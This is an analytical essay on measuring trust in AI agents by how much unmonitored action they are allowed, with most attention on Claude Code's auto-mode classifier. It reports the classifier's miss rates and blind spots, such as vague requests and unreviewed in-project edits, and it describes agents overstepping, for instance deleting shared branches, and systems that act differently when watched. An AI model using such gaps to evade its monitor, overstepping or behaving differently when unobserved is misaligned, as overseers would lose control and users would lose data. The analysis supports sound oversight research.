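# Measuring trust in AI systems by how much unmonitored action they are allowed

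## Trust as an attitude and trust as permitted unmonitored action

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task by taking actions such as editing files, sending messages or placing orders. A company might have an agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders and makes about 10,000 payments a year. Someone at the company has to decide which payments a person or another program should check, either before the money leaves or soon enough afterwards to recover it. The company is exposed to every mistake if nothing is checked, but checking every payment uses up much of the labour that the agent was supposed to save.

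The amount a company lets an agent do without a check is also a measure of how far the company trusts it. This amount is the agent's permitted unmonitored action. Companies and regulators now limit it through approval settings for coding agents, scales that grade how work is divided between person and machine, tiers of access to a model's more dangerous capabilities, numerical risk budgets, and the published policies under which AI developers decide whether to train or release their strongest models. Each involves a threshold, a stated value or condition at which permission or oversight must change. One can ask of any threshold what it measures, how it was chosen, and whether anyone acts differently once a system crosses it.

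### Attitude, intention and behaviour

Most research on trust in machines begins with the person's state of mind. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. In their model, beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to the behaviour of relying on the machine. They distinguish trust from reliance because other things also affect what people do. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but still do the job by hand because there is no time to switch it on.

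Lee and See are concerned with calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. In one of their cases, the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that might have helped them.

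*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness, or intention, which comes one step after an attitude. The truster is willing to be vulnerable to another party, expecting that party to do something important, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". According to *Trust Us*, researchers cite these two papers most often for a definition of trust, and a simple model connects them, in which a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk to form the intention.

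The second definition already refers to monitoring, and the link between monitoring and trust has a longer history. Mayer and colleagues say their wording parallels that of Diego Gambetta, who in 1988 treated trust as a probability high enough that one would consider cooperating with the other person. In the volume Gambetta edited that year, Partha Dasgupta described trust as coming before one can monitor what others do. In 2013 the philosopher Annette Baier wrote that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits".

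Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, quote both Dasgupta and Baier and turn the idea into a quantity. They treat trust as a property of one party's reliance on another for a particular goal. It falls as planned monitoring rises, and it grows when the truster expects better results from the same monitoring. In their example, Claire, a chief executive, will gain $150,000 if a project succeeds and lose $100,000 if it fails. She thinks that $65,000 of supervision will give her team an 86% chance of success, so her expected gain minus her expected loss is $115,000. She would have trusted the same team less if she had planned more supervision, and more if she had expected better odds for the same $65,000. Loi and colleagues advise comparing degrees of trust only where the context is the same, including the possible gain, the possible loss and the price of monitoring.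 The share of actions that an AI agent takes unchecked therefore means little unless one knows how much loss each action could cause.

Other writers leave the state of mind out of the definition entirely. For the economist James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, a principal trusts an agent if she assigns him a task and lets him act without direct monitoring. If she mistrusts him, she pays to observe and verify. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, describes trust partly as a rate, how often one party checks on another. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) uses evolutionary game theory to apply the idea to whole populations, and measures trust by the frequency of strategies that reduce monitoring.

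Permitted unmonitored action belongs with these behavioural definitions. It shares the drawback that Lee and See identified, since behaviour has many causes, but an outsider can read it from settings and logs, and a rule can refer to it. It also comes in degrees, though not everyone accepts that trust does. In the textbook chapter *Can We See It?*, Marsh scores trust from −1 to +1 but holds that the decision to trust is all or nothing, so "trust, but verify" is not trust. A company that reviews one payment in ten is hard to place on that view and fits Baier's "economizing" better.

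### Why reliance is enough

The best-known objection also comes from Baier, who argued in 1986 that trust differs from reliance because it can be betrayed and not just disappointed. The stock example, which Loi and colleagues repeat, is Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his regular walks. If Kant had stayed in bed one day, they would have had the wrong time but no reason to feel betrayed. Relying on a payments agent looks much like relying on Kant's walks, so on this view a count of unreviewed payments measures reliance rather than trust.

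The sensible reply is to give up the word "trust". To set a limit, the company needs to know how often the agent's payments do harm, how much harm they do, and how much of it a check would catch. None of that depends on whether the agent can betray anyone. Loi and colleagues' account is similarly neutral about which qualities make a party trustworthy, and it covers artificial agents as well as people.

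Even if we call unmonitored action trust, it is hard to interpret, because people also stop checking for reasons unrelated to confidence. Loi and colleagues imagine a worker so bad at taking correction that supervision achieves nothing. His boss gives him simple tasks and leaves him alone, but would watch him more closely if he were better at it. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate with parties they distrust when strong controls keep those parties in line. Similarly, if an agent takes a million unreviewed actions in a test environment from which no money can leave, that doesn't show what its owner would allow elsewhere. A count of unchecked actions therefore indicates trust only where the owner could have checked and nothing else contained the damage.

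An action is monitored if someone watches it or later reviews a record of it. *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust* discusses a case from Wanderer and Townsend (2013) in which parents watch their babysitter over a remote video feed. Most people's first reaction is to deny that these parents trust the babysitter, even if the parents never interfere. Under the definition used here, the babysitter has plenty of freedom but no unmonitored action. A payment log also counts as monitoring if an accountant reads it each evening, but not if nobody opens it.

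Someone has to grant permission for unmonitored action. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu lists authorisation and bounded scope among five conditions for legitimate delegation to AI agents. Users must be able to choose what authority they hand over and to revoke it, and that authority must have limits, such as a spending cap. Authority that an agent gets from default settings fails the authorisation condition, so nobody has permitted the resulting unmonitored action in any useful sense.

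### Two oversight budgets and one formula

"Oversight budget" can mean how much unchecked action an owner allows a system, measured in actions or in dollars of possible loss. It can also mean how much checking the owner has available, measured in reviewers' hours or in computing power for an automated monitor. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, uses "budget" in the second sense, for agents that must decide how much of a limited budget to use for verifying their peers.

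A formula connects the two. Let N be the number of actions, p the chance that any one of them is harmful, L the loss from a harmful action, r the share of actions that someone reviews, and d the share of harmful actions that a review catches. Then

expected loss = N·p·L·(1 − r·d)

Without review, the agent takes N·p harmful actions on average, each causing a loss of L. Reviewers see a share r of these actions and catch a share d of those they see, so review prevents a fraction r·d of the loss. The miss rate of a review is 1 − d, the share of reviewed harmful actions it fails to catch.

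Suppose the payments agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, a wrong payment costs $5,000, and the company will accept an expected loss of $10,000 a year. With no review, 10,000 payments a year carry an expected loss of $50,000. To reduce that to $10,000, review must catch 80% of all bad payments (r·d = 0.8). If reviewers catch 90% of the bad payments they review, the company must review about 89% of all payments. If they catch half, reviewing every payment still leaves an expected loss of $25,000.

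| Share of payments reviewed | Expected loss if reviews catch 90% | Expected loss if reviews catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 50% | $27,500 | $37,500 |
| 89% | about $10,000 | about $27,800 |
| 100% | $5,000 | $25,000 |

So with a catch rate below 80%, the company cannot meet its budget through review alone. It has to find a better check or a more accurate agent, or let the agent handle less money. Approval prompts in coding agents have begun to provide data on how well human reviewers do in practice.

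Now suppose the company's staff can review only 2,000 payments a year and catch 90% of the bad ones they review. The expected loss is $5 for an unreviewed payment and 50 cents for a reviewed one. The reviewed payments use up $1,000 of the $10,000, leaving $9,000 for 1,800 unreviewed payments. The agent may therefore make 3,800 payments a year instead of 10,000. If the company doubles its reviewing staff, the total rises to 5,600, but the number of unreviewed payments it can allow falls to 1,600. Because increasing one oversight budget can reduce the other, it helps to specify which is meant.

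Burgess describes a related trade-off with an equation in which doubt about a partner equals the work of checking plus the risk accepted. The work of checking grows with the square of the checking rate, which Burgess bases on an analogy with kinetic energy and doesn't support with data. Dividing doubt into checking and accepted risk is still sound, because the owner accepts the risk of whatever goes unchecked.

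The expected-loss formula is crude in several ways. It assumes that reviewers pick payments at random, but a sensible company would look hardest at large sums and new suppliers. It leaves out false alarms, the harmless payments that a check blocks, and it treats d as constant however tired the reviewers get. It also doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare ruinous ones. For example, a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $100 million has the same expected value as two ordinary bad payments. Finally, the formula requires a figure for p, which the owner of a new agent has to estimate from a short record that may contain no failures. Software engineers use a comparable scheme for outages, called an error budget, but they can usually count their outages.

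### What a clean record can establish

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With a failure rate of p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a value very close to 3/n when p is small. If the failure rate were higher than that, n trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time.

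For the payments agent to run with no review and stay within its $10,000, p must be no more than 1 in 5,000. By the rule of three, showing this takes 15,000 clean payments, or a year and a half of work. Somebody has to check all 15,000 to confirm they were clean. If the check catches only half of the bad payments, a clean record bounds only the rate of failures that the check can find, and the company needs 30,000 payments. Strictly, the count starts again with each new version of the underlying model.

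The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, but an agent's errors tend to have common causes. Say the 15,000 payments went to 150 suppliers, each with its own invoice format, and the agent reads any given format either always correctly or always wrongly. The company has then observed only 150 independent trials. The upper bound on the chance that the agent will misread the next supplier's format is 2%, a hundred times the 0.02% the company would get by counting every payment as a trial.

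A harder problem arises if behaviour changes under observation. James models this with an employer who can either trust a worker or monitor him, where a monitored worker who is caught shirking loses his job and his pay. Some workers who would shirk if trusted therefore work honestly if watched, so the probability of honest work is higher under monitoring whenever the wage and the chance of detection are above zero. A record collected under monitoring therefore overstates how honestly the same people will work once the monitoring stops. The inference fails in the same way for any system that can tell when it is being checked and behaves differently as a result. More monitored trials do not help, because they still measure only monitored behaviour. Motive, which dropped out of the argument along with betrayal, matters again here because it affects whether the record predicts unmonitored behaviour.

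### An experiment on trust between AI agents

The behavioural definition does not require a human truster. In June 2026 Chen, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used it to measure how far AI agents trust one another in a four-agent survival game. Each agent holds one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes only if an agent volunteers a password made up of all four answers. In each round an agent can pass, volunteer, or pay one of its four coins to look at a teammate's puzzle and solve it independently. A wrong password kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Three of the agents run on the model under test, and the fourth follows a script, so Chen controls when it gives wrong answers. The others never see its errors and have to infer them from conflicting answers or a teammate's death.

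Trust is how much less often a model checks its partner than a version of the same model with no memory of earlier games. The baseline is needed because some models check less than others regardless of trust. GPT-5.4-mini checked a partner it knew nothing about less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked one with a perfect record. Raw counts would therefore have made GPT-5.4-mini look more trusting, when it simply checks less.

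| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Partner always right | Change | After one failure, in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

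Four of the six models came to check a reliable partner far less. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, and the evidence on GPT-5.4-mini is unclear because its drop is statistically significant in Chen's main results but not in the statistical appendix. The samples are small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures.

A single failure in the first game limited trust even though the partner was right in the next ten games. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking about as much as it would have with no history. Sonnet's checking ended up at the same level with or without the failure, an exception that Chen's summary omits. When the partner first earned trust over three games and then failed twice, checks rose again, from 1.33 to 2.51 per game for Opus and from 2.20 to 2.87 for Sonnet. The models also differed in which partners they checked. After the single early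 failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the partner that had erred, up from 7% at baseline, while Opus and Sonnet kept spreading theirs across the team.

Trust generally recovered more slowly than it formed, and most models had not returned to their lowest level of checking by the end of eleven games. The timing of failures mattered more than their number. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit after failures in games one and two, but only 24% after failures in games one and five. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. An agent that only tallied the evidence would have been at least as wary in the second case, where one of the failures was more recent.

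GPT-5.1, which checked least once it had a reliable partner, earned the most coins in all six scenarios. Flash earned the fewest in all six, and 99% of its agents' deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. Chen concludes that compulsory maximal checking is not a safety policy. The game only partly supports this conclusion, because it kills an agent in every round without a volunteer, whereas a task such as a supplier payment can usually wait a day. The scripted partner also failed at most three times in eleven games. The method still applies outside the game. It combines a costly check, a known track record, and a baseline that removes ordinary caution from the measurement.

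### When a threshold binds

An owner can measure unmonitored action carefully, set a threshold using sound arithmetic, and then ignore it. A threshold is binding if it changes what the owner does even when that is burdensome, and if the owner cannot waive it at will. Suppose the payments company adopts a rule that the agent returns to full review if it makes more than two bad payments in a month. Four tests help to decide whether this rule is binding.

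1. People can observe the trigger. Reviewers can count the bad payments they find. They cannot observe that p has risen above 1 in 5,000. Even the count needs care, because a company that reviews fewer payments will find fewer bad ones and trip its own rule less often.
2. The owner has fixed the consequence in advance. "Full review from the next working day" passes. "Management will reassess the agent's permissions" does not, since the reassessment can end with no change.
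3. Someone other than the beneficiary can enforce it. If the manager whose savings depend on the agent also decides whether the rule applies, the rule is a statement of that manager's intentions. An auditor with the power to suspend the agent's bank access would change that, and so would an insurer or a regulator with similar powers.
4. The owner has applied it when doing so was costly. Returning to full review in a quiet month proves little. Doing it at the end of the financial year, with invoices piling up and staff on leave, is better evidence.

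An outsider can usually settle the first two tests by reading the rule. The third depends on who holds which powers, inside the company and under the law. The fourth requires a history, which a new threshold lacks, so a rule that has never been triggered should be marked "unknown" on that test.

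## Approval prompts and auto mode in Claude Code

Programmers decide how closely to check a coding agent, and the software records their decisions. Anthropic has published such records for its coding agent, Claude Code, which reads and edits a project's files and runs shell commands. These commands are typed instructions that can install a program, delete a folder or send data to another machine. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before each command or edit unless the user had told it not to.

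### What users allow

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. People with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

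Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of method, with beginners checking each action beforehand and veterans watching the work and stepping in. The technology news site The Decoder was more sceptical, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The reasons people gave for interrupting support The Decoder's reading. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions, the most common reasons were that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) and that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Other users had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. In most of these cases, users were steering the work, which shows that they were paying some attention but not that they would notice a dangerous command in time.

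Interruption also comes too late for some mistakes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a June follow-up on about 400,000 sessions, found that each user instruction sets off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A user who interrupts partway through can prevent the remaining actions but can't undo a permanent deletion that has already happened.

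The rise in automatic approval may also be weaker evidence of growing trust than it seems. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily may have trusted it more from the start. Anthropic adds that Claude Code started everyone on manual approval, and some users may have been slow to change a setting they never liked.

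The same study measured how long the agent works without stopping. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened a little. The growth was smooth across model releases. If better models alone had caused it, one would expect a jump at each release, so Anthropic thinks users' habits and product improvements also contributed.

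These times can't be compared directly with the longer ones reported by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert nearly five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the five hours measure a task's difficulty, and that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so a model with this score might never work for five hours. METR's tests also involve no real consequences and no user who might interrupt, whereas few people would leave an agent alone with a task it fails half the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures aren't comparable, but still presents them together as evidence of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. That may be true, but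 this comparison can't establish it.

METR's chart no longer gives dependable figures for the strongest models. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities had become harder to measure.

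### Why people stop reading the prompts

In its June study, Anthropic used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and work out who made them. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

Permission prompts cover execution, which users have mostly handed over to Claude. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Anthropic concludes that many people approve individual actions by reflex.

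The 3% alone doesn't prove this. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject 0.1%. Users' settings are better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that exempts some shell commands from approval, and many of these rules exempted almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. All of this counts as permitted unmonitored action, but much of it probably reflects irritation with the prompts more than confidence in the agent.

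Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, makes the more practical complaint that approving every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions run for hours or one person runs several at once. The self-driving vehicle company Nuro, for example, has research agents that work overnight, when nobody is there to approve commands.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode hands the approvals to a classifier, which is a language model with instructions to separate acceptable actions from dangerous ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the design in March 2026. It works as follows:

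1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, except that auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead. Programmers can review these later through version control, the software that keeps a history of changes to a project.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. In a fast first pass, the classifier answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately.
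4. If the first pass flags an action, the classifier considers it again and reasons step by step before it decides.
5. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and the user has to approve actions by hand. If the program is running without a user, it shuts down.

The classifier counts as a monitor, so the unmonitored actions are those in the first two steps, except edits that someone reads soon afterwards. Switching to auto mode therefore reduces the agent's unmonitored action if the user had been skipping all prompts, and replaces one monitor with another if the user had been reading every prompt.

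The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's own explanations, because Anthropic worried that the agent could persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent if something looks suspicious. Because of these restrictions, if an agent proposes to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or guessed it. When Anthropic tried adding the agent's messages and the material it had read, the classifier became worse at catching dangerous actions. When it received only the proposed actions, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

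The classifier checks each action against more than 20 blocking rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then against what the user asked for. The rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, disabling security logs and bypassing review. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a project's code. The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague and the deletion was permanent.

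Anthropic tuned the classifier for cases like this one, where an agent tries to help but goes too far, and for honest mistakes about how much an action will affect. The same check applies to an agent that an attacker has hijacked or that pursues its own goal, but Anthropic had fewer real examples of these to tune it on. In March, Anthropic reported that it had not seen agents pursuing their own goals in practice.

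### The March results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

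The second pass makes auto mode tolerable to use, but it lets more dangerous actions through. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, as before, then over 10,000 actions the second pass prevents about 810 false alarms and misses about one more dangerous action. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff. Since a false alarm usually leads only to a retry, the tradeoff makes sense only if the average dangerous action does less damage than 810 retries, which isn't the case when the agent can delete a production database.

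The 17% comes from only 52 actions, nine of which the classifier missed. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%, so the true miss rate could plausibly be half the published one or nearly double it. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged. It therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those.

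Anthropic said auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping prompts, but acknowledged that it was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, also emphasised that about one in six dangerous actions still got through. Neither source had an estimate of how many the average human reviewer would have caught.

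### The experiment with 1,053 testers

For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

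They refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

The testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but it doesn't explain why the testers' rate was so low at the start. Showing them fewer prompts might only have kept it near 17%.

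The results suggest that requiring both a person and the classifier to approve each command would add very little to using the classifier alone. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier let through. These figures imply that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

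There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Anthropic sells Claude Code, commissioned the study, and published the results in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. An engineer connected to her employer's live database might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and people tend to be more diligent when they are watched, as in James's model of the monitored worker. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Still, developers working in their own code would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier, which seems unlikely for commands they see dozens of times a day.

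The figure for the classifier may be less reliable than the one for people. Anthropic doesn't report how many different dangerous commands the study used. If the vendor repeated a few dozen commands, the study included 1,053 people but only a few dozen independent tests of the classifier, much like the payments agent that handles 15,000 invoices in 150 formats. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", so the experiment provides little evidence about commands whose danger depends on what the user meant.

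### Evidence from real sessions

To study real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

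This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but it has other weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic does not report how often people agreed with its grades. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, with 1,000 flagged under manual approval and 3,000 under auto mode, serious harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates needed to check this.

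Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of the attacks, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement carried over to the unseen attacks, so Anthropic had done more than patch particular examples. But Apollo designed these attacks to be malicious, and an agent that misunderstands a vague request may be harder to recognise.

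### A test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on vague requests in April, without Anthropic's involvement. They wrote 128 requests from DevOps, the work of deploying and running software. A summary, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, lists the tasks as cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files. The user's aim was always clear, but the request could be vague about which items to touch, how far the effects could spread or how risky the operation was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

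This was partly because auto mode allowed 36.8% of the actions without consulting the classifier. The classifier checked the other 160, blocking 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so its decisions on these requests gave almost no information about whether an action was dangerous.

Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different actions. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions somebody had already recognised as going too far, and the testers' commands were obviously dangerous. Ji and colleagues chose actions whose safety depended on what the user had in mind. Anthropic had already found the same weakness on a smaller scale. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier recognised that an action was destructive but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

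The 81% is also open to some doubt. According to besthub.dev, another Claude model labelled each action as right or wrong, with people checking its work. Some of the misses are debatable, because reasonable people may disagree about what a deliberately ambiguous request authorised. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April, and it now checks, for example, whether a project has unsaved work before allowing a command that could discard it. In October, *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which used auto mode as a baseline for a new approval system, noted that permitted file operations inside the working folder still skip the classifier.

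### What the catch rates are worth

We can compare these results using the expected-loss formula. If a coding agent runs 10,000 commands a year with the same error rate and cost per error as the payments agent, its expected loss without any check is also $50,000.

| Check on every command | Dangerous commands caught | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $47,500 |
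| Testers overall | 13.6% | $43,200 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | $41,500 |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests | 19% | $40,500 |
| Auto mode, 52 real oversteps | 83% | $8,500 (about $5,000 to $15,000) |
| Auto mode, same commands as the testers | 89% | $5,500 |

Only the results for the testers overall and those in the last row can be compared fairly, because they cover the same commands. On those commands, switching from human approval to auto mode cuts the expected loss by 87%. An owner who will accept an expected loss of $10,000 a year could let the agent run about 2,300 commands a year under human approval, or about 18,000 under auto mode.

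The advantage depends heavily on how many dangerous commands are ambiguous. Auto mode catches 89% of the clear cases and 19% of the ambiguous ones. If more than about one dangerous command in eight is ambiguous, it falls below the 80% needed to stay within $10,000. Neither Anthropic nor Ji and colleagues estimated this share. It probably varies a lot between teams, since some users write precise instructions and others ask an agent to tidy up. We also don't know how well people would judge the ambiguous requests, because the testers never saw them. Knowing what they meant should help users who read the prompt.

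### Who set the bar

Anthropic says it spent several months testing whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". Anthropic chose that standard, ran or commissioned the tests and decided that auto mode had passed. On 14 August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode later became the starting mode on every plan. In late October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

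Comparing auto mode with the average user is reasonable because a default mostly affects people who never choose a setting, so the relevant baseline is how they would actually have behaved, not how a careful reviewer would have. But average users set a very low bar. A classifier that caught only 20% of the dangerous commands in the tester study would have passed. The prompts that wore people down were also part of Anthropic's own product, so the company was partly measuring the failure of its earlier design. A second, absolute standard would help, such as a maximum miss rate on a fixed set of cases that includes ambiguous ones. Anthropic has not announced any miss rate at which it would stop making auto mode the default.

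It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The tester study gives some reason to doubt that they will do this well, though it tested routine prompts. Someone who sees a prompt once a week, for an operation she knows is risky, may pay much closer attention than someone who has answered 50 that afternoon. The high rejection rate for plans also suggests that people can review properly when asked about something they care about. Anthropic argued in February that rules requiring a human to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its later experiment supports that claim for individual commands, but doesn't show that human approval is useless when reserved for a few important decisions.

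Auto mode's closest equivalent to a binding threshold is its limit of three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The software counts the blocks, the consequence is fixed in advance, and it applies even when stopping is disruptive, such as in the middle of an overnight run. Anthropic hasn't explained why it chose three and 20. If false alarms were independent and happened at the March rate of 0.4%, three in a row would almost never occur by chance, and it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate 20. At the rate Ji and colleagues found for ambiguous requests, any three harmless actions would all be blocked about 3% of the time. The limit should therefore rarely interrupt routine work, but it could often interrupt an agent working from vague instructions, which is arguably when a person should check its work.

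However, the limit binds only the agent, not its user. A user can change modes with a keystroke or from a menu, and one mode skips the permission checks. Administrators can set the default for their organisation or disable auto mode. The classifier is meant never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, but Anthropic notes that users can still leave auto mode or run the command themselves. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, the settings file inside a project can't turn on auto mode or the mode that skips prompts, so a programmer who downloads someone else's project doesn't inherit either mode from it.

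The change of default also largely left the riskiest users alone. People who had fixed their own default kept it, and others who had chosen a different one might see one message asking whether to switch. Many sessions that used to start without any prompts may therefore still do so. For everyone else, the share of sessions in auto mode is no longer a good measure of trust. Turning on automatic approval used to be a decision to let the agent act, but now a session can start in auto mode because the user has never opened the settings, which fails Mateescu's authorisation condition.

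## Autonomy levels and Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Auto mode approves or blocks one command at a time. Many companies and regulators grant permission in larger steps by moving a whole system up a scale of autonomy levels. Each level describes how a person and a system split the work and its supervision.

Most of these scales are modeled on one for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver has to take over when it signals. A level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over as long as it stays within set limits, such as one city in good weather. A level 5 car has no such limits.

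Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, built a similar scale for AI agents and named each level after the user's role:

1. Operator: the user makes the decisions and calls on the agent for help with particular steps.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any point.
3. Consultant: the agent leads, and asks the user for preferences or expert knowledge.
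4. Approver: the agent works alone and asks only for consent to risky actions, or to others the user has listed.
5. Observer: the agent doesn't ask. The user can read a log of what it did and has an emergency stop.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. The payments agent would be at level 4 if it asked for approval only above $20,000, whether it got one payment in ten wrong or one in 10,000. Because the scale doesn't include an error rate, a company can't use it to decide when an agent is reliable enough for the next level. It also doesn't measure how much the agent does unmonitored, which at level 5 depends on whether the observer reads the log.

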